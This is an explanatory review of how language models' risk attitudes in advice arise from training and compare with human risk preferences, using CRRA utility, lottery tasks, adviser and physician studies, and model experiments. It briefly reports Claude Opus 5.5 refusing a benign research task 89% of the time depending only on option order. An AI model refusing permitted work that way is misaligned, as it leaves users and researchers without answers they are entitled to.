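# How language models' risk attitudes in advice arise from training and compare with human risk preferences

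## What is a risk attitude, and when does advice reveal one?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. People ask these chatbots for advice about jobs, savings and symptoms. A good answer depends on the facts of the case and on a risk attitude, which is how readily someone accepts a wider spread of outcomes for a better average, for a given set of beliefs about the odds.

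Suppose a user earns £40,000 a year in a secure job and asks whether to leave it for a start-up. She thinks the move is equally likely to double her income or halve it. One adviser tells her to go, because she would earn £50,000 on average, £10,000 more than now. Another tells her to stay, because living on £20,000 would hurt her more than £80,000 would help her. Both advisers accept her odds and figures, and disagree only about how much weight to give the downside.

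### Putting a number on risk aversion

The £50,000 is the start-up job's expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Someone who chooses by expected value alone is risk-neutral. Someone who prefers a safer option to a riskier one with a higher expected value is risk-averse.

Economists measure risk attitudes with simple choices, such as one between a sure £100 and a 50% chance of £300 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth £150 on average, so a risk-neutral person takes it, but many sensible people would take the £100. The usual explanation comes from expected utility theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the person values it, and a rational person picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of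 those numbers. If each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, £300 has less than three times the utility of £100, so the sure £100 can have the higher expected utility.

Economists measure risk aversion by how sharply the utility curve bends. A common formula for the curve is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), which Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, wrote as u(x) = x^(1−r), or the logarithm of x when r is 1. A risk-neutral person has an r of zero, and r rises with risk aversion. A person is indifferent between a sure £100 and an even chance of £300 when 100^(1−r) equals half of 300^(1−r). This simplifies to 3^(1−r) = 2, so r is about 0.37. Anyone with a higher r takes the £100. At an r of 0.5, the gamble is worth only as much as a sure £75. In the start-up case, a person is indifferent when r is exactly 1.

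The £100 calculation leaves out the person's other money, and a coefficient means little unless one knows what wealth the researcher counted. If £20,000 of savings is added to every outcome, she would need an r of about 97 to turn the gamble down. Holt and Laury also mention that many economists believe the risk aversion needed to explain cautious play for small sums would imply absurd caution over large ones.

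Loss aversion is another way to model the preference for the £100, besides a curved utility function. Loss-averse people judge outcomes from a reference point and count a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If the person already thinks of the £100 as hers, the gamble becomes a coin flip between losing £100 and gaining £200. Someone who counts losses double would see that flip as break-even. If the same offer is described so that she owns nothing yet, her loss aversion no longer affects her choice, although the final sums are identical.

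In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak offers a different account, arguing that a rational person may care about "global" features of an option, such as its worst possible outcome. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. If the weight is the probability squared, a 50% chance counts as 25%. The gamble is then worth £75 even to someone who values every pound equally.

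Buchak thereby separates dislike of risk from the declining value of extra money. Ordinary expected utility theory represents both with one curve. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. A person who takes a small sure sum over a chance of a large one may want certainty, or may have no use for the large sum.

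### The standard tasks

Economists and psychologists developed several tasks to measure risk attitudes in people, and researchers now give the same tasks to language models. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave five of these tasks to 50 models, a hundred times each.

The easiest way to measure a model's risk attitude is to ask it to rate its willingness to take risks from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (very willing). Such ratings can be hard to interpret even with people because, as the economist Catherine Eckel notes in IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences*, laypeople tend to think of risk as danger, while economists mean something closer to the spread of outcomes around an average.

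For models, there is also doubt about whether self-ratings have much to do with behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of four small models, then compared their questionnaire answers with their play in two risk-taking games. Pushing the models towards descriptions of a risk-taking personality clearly changed their questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed their play in none of 40. A self-rating is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do, let alone what it will advise.

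The investment game of Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters replaces the rating with a decision. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, the player has $10 and may stake any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times it. Each dollar staked gains 0.33 × $2.50 − 0.67 × $1, or about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral player stakes everything. Holding money back indicates risk aversion, though often only a mild degree of it. Under CRRA, if the player's other wealth is ignored, a player who stakes half of the $10 has an r of about 0.14, and a player with an r of 0.5 stakes about $1.29.

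The wording of the game can also be misread. If "win two and a half times" means the total paid back, including the stake, then each dollar staked loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral player would stake nothing. A model that read it this way would look extremely cautious even if it were only maximising expected value. Studies also use different odds (Eckel describes a version with a 50% chance of winning), which makes raw stakes hard to compare. The game also cannot distinguish risk-seeking players from risk-neutral ones, because both stake everything.

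Eckel and Grossman's menu avoids that last problem. The player picks one of six gambles, each with even odds. The coefficients below come from the CRRA formula, again assuming the player has no other wealth.

| Option | Low or high payoff | Average | Best choice if r is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 or 28 | 28 | above 3.46 |
| B | 24 or 36 | 30 | 1.16 to 3.46 |
| C | 20 or 44 | 32 | 0.71 to 1.16 |
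| D | 16 or 52 | 34 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| E | 12 or 60 | 36 | 0 to 0.50 |
| F | 2 or 70 | 36 | below 0 |

Options E and F have the same average, so only someone who likes risk for its own sake has reason to prefer F.

Researchers use lottery lists to find the point at which a person switches from a safe option to a risky one. In Holt and Laury's list, each of ten rows pairs a safe lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, with a risky one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from one in ten in the top row to certainty in the bottom row. A risk-neutral person chooses the safe lottery in the first four rows and then switches to the risky one. Four safe choices correspond to an r between −0.15 and 0.15, and six to an r between 0.41 and 0.68. A simpler list keeps one gamble fixed and varies a sure sum against it. The sum at which the person switches is the certainty equivalent, the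 amount the gamble is worth to that person.

These tasks are all meant to measure the same curve, but their results agree only loosely. Eckel cites a study of about 1,000 Canadian adults in which results from the menu and from the lottery list correlated at just 0.38. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that even moving an option to another place on a menu could change the value a model attached to it. To support a claim that models are more cautious than people, researchers need to give both the same task, and preferably more than one.

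### Four things that look like caution

A model that recommends staying when asked about the start-up may simply be overestimating the danger. If it puts the chance of success below one in three, the expected income falls under £40,000, and even a risk-neutral adviser would recommend staying. Weber and Milliman raised this issue for people in *Perceived Risk Attitudes*, pointing out that someone may choose differently in different situations because they perceive the risks differently, even if their attitude to risk is the same.

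In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate perceived danger from risk attitude. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, sorted patients by urgency and invested money. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, and the researchers defined risk attitude as the link between the rating and the decision. Two participants who give the same rating but decide differently therefore have different attitudes. The separation is imperfect because the scoring in the patient task penalised under-triage (care less urgent than the patient needs) more heavily than over-triage (care more urgent than the patient needs), so some of the caution there could be an attempt to score well.

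A model may instead accept the even odds and dislike the risk itself. In CRRA terms it advises as though r were above 1.

An adviser may instead give harm extra weight. Its harm weight is the number of units of expected benefit it requires to offset one unit of expected harm, so an even-handed adviser has a harm weight of 1. Relative to the user's present income, the start-up carries an expected benefit of £20,000 (a 50% chance of a £40,000 rise) and an expected harm of £10,000 (a 50% chance of a £20,000 fall). An adviser with a harm weight above 2 therefore tells her to stay. This resembles loss aversion, but the harm weight describes the adviser, and the user may feel quite differently about losses.

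In other cases, harm weight and risk aversion can lead to different advice. A user might have to choose between a certain rise of £10,000 and an even chance of a £25,000 rise or no rise. Neither option would leave her worse off than now, so harm weight doesn't affect the advice, and only a risk-averse adviser would recommend the certain rise. A medicine with a certain mild side effect and a certain, somewhat larger benefit involves no risk, but an adviser with a high enough harm weight would still advise against it.

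Actual replies combine these reasons. Mikaelson and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 choose a fund for teachers' pensions. In one trial, the options were a sure 6% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%. The model chose the safe fund, though it wrote that the gamble had the higher average return. Its reasons included the harm a shortfall would do to retirees who could not easily absorb it, the limited use of a surplus, and a fund manager's legal duty of prudence. The researchers warn that such explanations may not reflect what produced the choice.

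A model can also decline to recommend an option by refusing to answer, attaching disclaimers to every option, or referring the user to a professional. A referral may be good advice if the professional knows something the model does not. But a non-answer cannot be placed on a scale of risk aversion because it does not rank the options, and the user still has to decide.

The many refusals of a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, do not seem to reflect risk aversion, although Mikaelson and colleagues at one point describe them as a more extreme form of it. In their task about how much independence an AI system should have, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. A real preference for safety should not depend on the order of the options. The researchers left the model out of their main analysis.

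Studies differ in how they handle refusals, which can change the results. When Ouyang and colleagues asked models to name their own risk attitude, they counted refusals separately. In the investment game, where refusals were rare, they replaced each one with the model's average stake.

Unlike the start-up example, most real requests come without odds and involve more than money. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, includes a dilemma about leaving a stable job for an art residency, which it treats as a conflict between the values of self-direction and security. An adviser who recommends the stable job may be risk-averse, or may think that the person cares more about security than about art.

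### Choosing and recommending

A gamble that a model plays for itself is only indirect evidence about its advice. In people, researchers have measured both the risks they take for themselves and the advice they give. A survey in Williams College's *Interactive Window* measures the first with a bet almost identical to the start-up bet. Respondents imagine being their family's only earner, with a guaranteed income for life, and say whether they would take an equally good job with a 50-50 chance of doubling or halving that income.

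In Nathan Kogan and Michael Wallach's 1964 questionnaire, described in UBC Sauder's *Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire (CDQ)*, respondents imagine advising other people. One of the twelve items concerns Mr B, who has a severe heart ailment and must either change many of his habits or have an operation that could cure or kill him. Respondents state the lowest chance of success at which they would choose the operation.

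The same method works for the start-up. A risk-neutral, even-handed adviser would require a one-in-three chance of success. An adviser with an r of 1 would require one in two, as would an adviser with no risk aversion and a harm weight of 2. The required probability therefore shows how cautious the advice is, but not whether the caution comes from risk aversion or from the extra weight on harm. Telling the two apart takes several cases with different structures.

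Some models choose differently when the outcome affects someone else. Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between a coin flip with an average payoff of 10 tokens and a range of sure amounts. Switching to the sure amount at about 9.5 tokens indicates risk neutrality, and switching lower indicates risk aversion. Opus 5 switched at 9.10 when choosing for itself and at 7.98 when choosing for a human. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 went from 9.60 to 7.76, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.50.

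People show a similar shift. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) found that the most common pattern was greater risk aversion when choosing for others. The models, though, were instructed to estimate what the human would prefer, so their lower switch points may come from predicting that humans are cautious rather than from the models being more cautious themselves. Deciding for someone also differs from advising them, because a person can reject advice.

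### Where a model's attitude could come from

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage could affect its advice. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. It computes a score for every possible token and turns the scores into probabilities, which the software uses to draw one token. When a prompt allows only the reply "A" or "B", the gap between the two scores shows how strongly the model favors one reply over the other. Buchanan and Foster used such gaps to measure what they call a default risk attitude, the one a model shows when its instructions don't specify how to handle the trade-off.

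After pretraining alone, a model continues a text about quitting a job the way such texts usually go. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, many of them written or selected by people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may follow. Human raters compare or grade the model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters marked down bold advice more readily than timid advice, this process would pass their preference on to the assistant, even if nobody intended it.

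## How much risk do people take for themselves and for those they advise?

Raters can pass their preferences on to an assistant, so a cautious assistant may be no more cautious than the people who trained it. Judging whether its advice is too cautious requires knowing how much risk people accept for themselves and for those they advise.

In simple tasks, most people show some risk aversion. In Holt and Laury's experiment, most participants chose the safer lottery more often than a risk-neutral person would, even for prizes of a few dollars. They became even more cautious when the researchers multiplied the real prizes by twenty or more.

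Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, found a similar leaning towards safety among 1,337 Norwegian financial advisers, managers and other employees. They considered a hypothetical choice between a safe plan and a risky one, and rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the safe plan) to 9 (strongly for the risky plan), with 5 meaning no preference. Average ratings ranged from about 3.2 to 4.7, depending on the group and the wording.

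### How widely people differ

Individuals vary widely around such averages. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the Global Preference Survey, which measured the risk attitudes of about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Each respondent made five hypothetical choices between a sure sum and an even chance of a fixed prize or nothing. The interviewer raised or lowered the sure sum after each answer to approach the respondent's certainty equivalent. Respondents also rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The researchers chose these two measures because they predicted choices in experiments with real money, and combined them with roughly equal weight into a single score.

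The score has a world average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so it shows who takes more risk than whom, but not the average person's CRRA coefficient.

Sub-Saharan Africans score 0.34 on average for willingness to take risks, and Western Europeans score −0.11. The ten most risk-tolerant countries are all in Africa or the Middle East. But differences between countries account for only 9% of the variation in scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from sub-Saharan Africa is more willing to take risks than a random Western European only about 63% of the time.

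Some of the variation within countries is noise, because people answer the same question differently on different days. Even if noise made up two-thirds of all the variation, which Falk and colleagues regard as very conservative, differences between countries would account for only about 27% of the true variation.

Women score about 0.17 lower than men, and they score lower in 95% of the countries. Sex is still a weak predictor of an individual's preference, since a random man is more willing to take risks than a random woman from the same country about 55% of the time. Age matters more. The survey's estimates imply that a 70-year-old scores about 0.58 lower than a 20-year-old of the same sex, country and mathematical confidence.

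PsyPost's *Study of 77 countries examines how hardship impacts risk taking* reports that willingness to take risks changes less with age and differs less between the sexes in Nigeria, Mali and Pakistan. The study links this pattern to hardship, including poverty and high homicide rates.

An adviser who knows only a user's age, sex and country therefore knows little about how much risk that user would accept.

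### Which human attitude?

The same person may also be cautious in one area of life and take risks in another, such as keeping all her savings in cash but going rock climbing every weekend. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) cites earlier findings that a person's risk preferences vary by domain, as does the weight they give to losses relative to gains. Part of this variation may come from beliefs about danger, as Weber and Milliman suggested. The climber, for example, may think that climbing is safe.

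Wording also affected how much risk people took. Each of Mayiwar's participants answered the same problem twice, once with the outcomes described as gains and once as losses, and all four groups were more willing to gamble in the loss version. Among the 271 financial advisers, the two answers correlated at only 0.36, so an adviser's answer to one version was a poor guide to their answer to the other.

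The phrase "ordinary human risk attitude" could thus mean the attitude of the average person or of the particular person asking. In the start-up example, a person with CRRA coefficient r should leave her job only if the chance of success is at least 1/(1 + 2^(1−r)). That is 41% for someone with an r of 0.5, 50% for an r of 1, and 67% for an r of 2. An adviser who treats everyone as having an r of 1 will wrongly advise the boldest of the three to stay when the chance of success is 45%, and the most cautious to leave when it is 60%.

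It could also mean what people choose on the spot or what they would choose after thinking it over. If someone changes her choice when the same outcomes are described as gains instead of losses, at most one of the two choices can be her considered view. In almost every country in the Global Preference Survey, people who rated themselves as good at maths were more willing to take risks. Some of the caution measured in surveys may therefore come from difficulty understanding the odds, although the correlation alone cannot establish that.

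Finally, it could mean what people do in life rather than in lotteries. The two are related, since Falk and colleagues found that risk-tolerant people were more likely to be self-employed and to smoke. But behaviour is an awkward standard for advice. Many smokers, for example, wish they had never started and would not want an adviser to adopt the risk attitude that their habit reveals.

### Choosing for someone else

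Advice affects someone else's life, so a fairer comparison is with the risks people take on another person's behalf. Batteux and colleagues combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants in which people made risky choices for themselves and for others. The table gives the difference in standard deviations. A positive number means people took more risk for others.

| Domain | Studies | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
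|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49 | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Relationships | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.85 |
| Medicine | 11 | −0.30 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Money | 31 | 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.17 |

The overall average is close to zero partly because opposite effects cancel out. People take more risks with a friend's love life than with their own, but are more careful with someone else's health. One explanation is social values theory, which holds that people choose for others whatever their society approves of. Society admires the risk of asking someone on a date but disapproves of gambling with a patient's life. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) tested the theory on physical safety, where it predicts more caution for others.

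The evidence is more limited than it may appear from the table. All the relationship studies used or adapted the same set of scenarios. Nearly all the money studies involved sums of two or three digits at most, so they provide little evidence about pensions or careers.

With money, people took slightly more risk for others than for themselves when the outcomes were framed as gains (0.16, just short of statistical significance) and less when they were framed as losses (−0.26). Batteux and colleagues had predicted this. People tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, and if emotion drives both tendencies, both should weaken when the money belongs to someone else, bringing choices closer to risk neutrality. *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, by Andersson, Holm and colleagues, likewise found in a large experiment on randomly selected Danes that people were less loss-averse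 when choosing for others.

A second meta-analysis, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), also found a small average difference. Mayiwar puts it at 0.10 standard deviations, but notes that the differences in its high-stakes hypothetical scenarios were much larger, between 0.66 and 0.78.

Mayiwar used scenarios of that kind and found almost no difference between choices for oneself and for others. The financial advisers chose a pension investment either for themselves or for a client, and their average preference for the risky plan was 3.45 for themselves and 3.19 for clients, a gap that chance could easily produce. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.36 standard deviations or more, and a supplementary analysis of just the plans they picked found that they chose the risky one less often for clients. Advisers may still be modestly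 more cautious for clients than for themselves.

Whether people appear more risk-averse for themselves or for others can depend on the method of measurement. Agranov and colleagues tested 300 American adults with two methods. In the usual method, participants choose between options for another person at no cost to themselves, and most were more risk-averse for themselves. In the researchers' own method, helping the other person costs money. Participants first identify a sure sum that they value as highly as a particular gamble. They then reveal how much money they would give up for another person to receive the sure sum, and how much for that person to receive the gamble. The most common pattern was to give up more for the sure sum, which indicates greater risk aversion on the other person's behalf.

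Human advisers seldom have a personal stake in their clients' outcomes, so the method that gives participants no stake looks more like ordinary advice. But such participants may answer carelessly, and this method's estimates were noisier. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 took less risk for a human than for themselves, a shift that people had shown under only one of the two methods.

Accountability for the result may affect how much risk people take more than whose money it is. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk with others' money than with their own. The difference disappeared when the researchers held them accountable. Too few studies had varied accountability for the meta-analysis to test its effect properly, but doctors' fear of lawsuits appears to have a similar effect on what they choose for patients.

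### What doctors recommend

Batteux and colleagues left out studies of advice. The best-known experiment on advice is Peter Ubel and colleagues' *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*. They gave American primary care doctors one of two scenarios and randomly assigned each doctor either to imagine being the patient or to recommend a treatment to a patient.

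The first scenario, given to 242 doctors, was a choice between two operations for colon cancer. According to The Hospitalist's *Physicians Would Choose Different Treatments for Themselves, Patients*, both operations cured 80% of patients without complications. With one, the remaining 20% died within two years. With the other, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. Of the doctors choosing for themselves, 37.8% picked the deadlier operation, while 24.5% of those advising a patient recommended it.

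The other 698 doctors considered a new strain of bird flu that killed 10% of those infected and put 30% in hospital. A treatment halved both rates, but its side effects killed 1% of patients and permanently paralysed 4%. When deciding for themselves, 62.9% of doctors refused the treatment, while 48.5% advised a patient to refuse it.

The doctors' choices depend on how bad they think each outcome is, or on how they feel about causing it. Their attitude to risk explains little, so the choices are weak evidence that doctors are more cautious with patients than with themselves. The deadlier operation differs from the alternative only in that 4% of patients die instead of living with a complication. Someone who thinks the complication is better than death has no reason to choose the deadlier operation, however much or little they dislike risk. In the flu scenario, which has almost the same structure,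 10% die without treatment, while with it about 6% die and 4% are paralysed.

Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, could explain part of the flu result. A doctor who refuses the treatment avoids the risk of being paralysed by it but accepts a greater chance of dying from the flu. Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) had tested this bias in *A matter of perspective* by asking people to imagine different roles. According to Scientific American, 2,400 participants considered a flu with a 10% chance of death and a vaccine with a 5% chance of death. Those who played a doctor, a parent or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those who played the patient.

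In these studies, advising made people more willing to intervene and less willing to accept deaths from doing nothing. In *Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?*, surgeons were also slightly more inclined to intervene when advising, recommending surgery for patients 44.2% of the time and choosing it for themselves 38.5% of the time.

The findings make it harder to claim that a chatbot's medical advice is too cautious, because an option that sounds careful, such as "wait and see", can be the more dangerous one. It is also unclear whether the doctors advised patients better than they chose for themselves. Ubel and colleagues thought that making a recommendation might protect doctors from some emotional errors, but they called the best choice in both scenarios debatable.

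### What financial advisers do with their clients' money

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) examined whether advisers adapt their advice to each client, which hypothetical scenarios cannot show. It used records from four large Canadian financial institutions, covering more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. The researchers measured each client's risky share, the proportion of the portfolio in equities.

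The advisers did respond to what clients told them, putting about 40% of the least risk-tolerant clients' money in risky assets and about 80% of the most risk-tolerant clients'. But all the client characteristics in the records, including age, income, occupation and stated risk tolerance, explained only 13% of the variation in risky share. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the risky share by 20 percentage points.

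Clients who like risk may seek out advisers who like it too, so the researchers studied clients who had changed advisers, which let them account for any lasting trait of the client, recorded or not. Such traits explained 30% of the variation, and adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 45%. Among advisers who invested at their own firm, the adviser's own risky share was by far the strongest predictor of what the clients held. The link with clients' characteristics may be weak partly because people's stated risk tolerance is unstable, but that would not explain why clients' portfolios resemble their adviser's.

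Advisers also led clients to take more risk. In 2001, new licensing rules reduced the supply of advisers everywhere in Canada except Quebec. Foerster and colleagues compared households in Quebec with those elsewhere and estimated that having an adviser raised the share of a household's portfolio in risky assets by about 30 percentage points, at least for households whose use of an adviser depended on the change. If equities return 6% a year more than safe assets, the extra risk earns about 1.8% of the portfolio a year. Clients paid about 1.7% a year more in fees than they would have for a lifecycle fund, which moves savers out of equities automatically as they age, so fees took almost all the reward for the added risk. Some clients may still have gained from other services, such as tax planning.

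A chatbot could be more cautious than these advisers without being too cautious. The advisers usually earned commissions from the funds they recommended, and they passed on their own preferences to clients who may not have shared them.

### Yardsticks for excessive caution

The meaning of "too cautious" depends on which of several human or theoretical standards a model is compared with.

| Yardstick | Advice is too cautious if the adviser... | Main difficulty |
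|---|---|---|
| Expected value | rejects an option with a higher average outcome | Treats most people's own caution as a mistake |
| The average person | demands better odds than most people do in the same task | Few recipients are average |
| The recipient's stated preference | demands better odds than this person does | Her answer may depend on the wording |
| The recipient's considered preference | demands better odds than she would after informed reflection | Nobody can observe it directly |
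| Real behaviour | warns against risks that similar people willingly take | Behaviour includes habits that people regret |
| Choices for others | demands better odds than people do on someone else's behalf | Results vary with the domain and the method |
| Professional advice | is more cautious than a human professional with the same client | Professionals disagree, and may be protecting themselves |

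Suppose a chatbot recommends the start-up only when the chance of success is at least 60%, which corresponds to an r of about 1.6. That is far too cautious by expected value, which requires only a one-in-three chance. It is also too cautious for a user with an r of 0.5, who would accept a 41% chance, but too bold for a user with an r of 2, who needs 67%. If choosing for others calls for extra caution, as some philosophers argue, even the user who would accept 41% might have no grounds for complaint.

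## Do models take less risk than people in the same tasks?

Some models take less risk than people in the same tasks and others take more, depending largely on how the model produces its answer. Conversational models that reply straight away, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, have often been more risk-averse than people in gambles. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, tend to come closer to maximizing expected value, so they often take more risk than the average person. But the studies measure different things, and some have flaws that could create or hide a difference between models and people.

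### Danger ratings and decisions

The study by Sun and colleagues covers the widest range of tasks. They tested 100 people and six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Qwen3 Max. Every model did each task 100 times.

In the drone task, participants steered a drone across a grid towards a goal while a hidden wind pushed it sideways. A flight counted as more cautious if the pilot used more moves on corrections and fewer on forward progress. In the medical task, participants watched a simulated patient's vital signs change and assigned one of five levels of urgency. In the investment task, they saw the price histories of three assets and divided their money among them. Putting more into the most volatile asset counted as bolder.

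The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). They used ordered logistic regression to estimate how likely a participant was to choose each category, given the participant's danger rating from 0 to 100. The log-odds of a decision in category k or below are θ_k − βx, where x is the danger rating divided by 100. The thresholds θ_k measure how readily the participant chooses cautious categories, and β measures how strongly the decisions respond to perceived danger. If β is negative, the participant becomes more cautious as perceived danger rises.

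The researchers then plotted the average category the regression predicts at each danger rating and calculated the area under the curve. Because danger is scaled from 0 to 1 on the x-axis, the area equals the average predicted category across all levels of danger, which lies between 1 and 5. Someone who picks category 5 at ratings below 50 and category 1 at ratings above 50 scores 3. Someone who switches at 30 is more cautious and scores 2.2.

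Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. From most to least cautious, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious of all six in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Leaving it out after seeing the results makes the agreement look stronger than it is, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Five models ranked at random would have the same order in all three tasks 1 time in 14,400, and being free to leave out any one of the six raises that to at most 1 in 2,400.

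Models could still rank in the same order across tasks because of how each one uses the rating scale. Suppose two models make the same decisions in the same situations, but one consistently rates the danger at 60 where the other rates it at 40. The first will look bolder in every task because it seems to accept more danger.

The individual tasks have problems too. Participants rated the danger of a drone flight after finishing it, so a careful pilot who hit nothing may have rated the same wind as less dangerous than a less careful pilot would. Besides penalising under-triage more heavily, the medical task required almost the same judgement twice, since the urgency levels describe how badly a patient needs care. In the investment task, all three assets had the same expected log-return, so extra risk earned little. An investor with an r of 1 who could hold only one asset would be indifferent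 between them, and anyone more risk-averse would choose the least volatile one.

Sun and colleagues report that the models' scores fell in a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very bold. They show this in a chart but don't give numbers for the human average or spread. We would expect a somewhat narrow range from so few models. If scores follow a bell curve, six people picked at random would cover only about half the range of 100 people. The human participants also had at most 15 minutes per task, so their scores are probably based on fewer decisions than the models' scores, which would make them noisier and more spread out.

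The position of the band matters more for judging whether models are too cautious. The models' scores did not fall towards the cautious end of the human range, as they would have if the models were far more cautious than people.

Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make models behave as developers intend, produces a moderate attitude to risk because it averages over human feedback. Their experiment cannot establish this because they did not compare any model before and after alignment training. They acknowledge elsewhere that the sources of the differences between models "cannot be determined from behavioral data alone".

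### Lotteries in four cities

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* that models were more cautious than people. They used surveys in which 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 taxi drivers in Dhaka and 145 people in Nanjing had chosen between lotteries. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, each respondent's age, sex, education, income and city, and told the models to answer as that person. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. The table shows the average CRRA coefficients they estimated.

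| City | Real respondents | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o was more risk-averse than the respondents in all four cities. The paper's abstract describes both GPT-4o and o1-mini as more risk-averse than the respondents, but o1-mini was less risk-averse than those in Hong Kong, by far the largest sample.

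Some of the gaps are very large. One Sydney lottery offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5, with an average payoff of 10.25. Ignoring any other wealth, that lottery is worth as much as a sure 7.3 at the respondents' average coefficient, 5.6 at o1-mini's and 1.7 at GPT-4o's.

The models were predicting other people's choices, however, so GPT-4o's high coefficient may mean that it overestimates how cautious people are. That would still matter for advice, because an adviser who overestimates a user's dislike of risk will recommend options that are too safe for her.

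Song and colleagues told the models to pay particular attention to differences in expected value, which should, if anything, have reduced their caution. But they also told the models to reply with only the chosen option, so GPT-4o could not write out a calculation.

### A betting game

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, found that some models took more risk than the human average and others took less. One of their experiments used the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which a coin is hidden under one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many boxes are each colour, guesses the colour of the box hiding the coin, and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their current score. The player wins the amount bet if the guess is correct and loses it otherwise. Five models and 120 students in Xi'an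 each played 64 rounds.

The students bet about 25% when the boxes were split six to four, and much more when the split was nine to one. The models adjusted their bets less. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet under 30% and GPT-4o under 50%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet over 60%. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, bet around 90% whatever the odds. Li and colleagues fitted a choice model to the bets and estimated that GPT-4o and Gemini were more risk-averse than the students and the other three were less risk-averse.

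A risk-neutral player would always bet the maximum 95% on the more common colour, because that gives the highest average score. Betting 95% is therefore not enough to justify the researchers' description of those three models as risk-seeking.

This game shows how reckless risk neutrality can be when gains and losses compound. With six boxes against four, a 95% bet multiplies the score by 1.19 on average. But a player who wins three rounds out of five, the average at these odds, keeps less than 2% of the starting score, because each loss removes 95% of the current score. The high average comes from rare winning streaks. A player with an r of 1 would bet 20% at six to four and 80% at nine to one. The students started at about that level and also raised their bets as the odds improved, so their caution was reasonable.

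### Models that reason before answering

The two players that took the most risk in that game were reasoning models. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested whether reasoning models differ from conversational ones more generally. They gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices between pairs of gambles, either stating the odds ("70% chance of $100") or listing past results. They also varied the order of the options, whether the options were framed as gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice.

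They then compared each participant's choices with those of an imaginary player who always takes the higher expected payoff. Among the leading models, the correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for reasoning models and less than 0.5 for conversational models. For people it was 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Neither group of models chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

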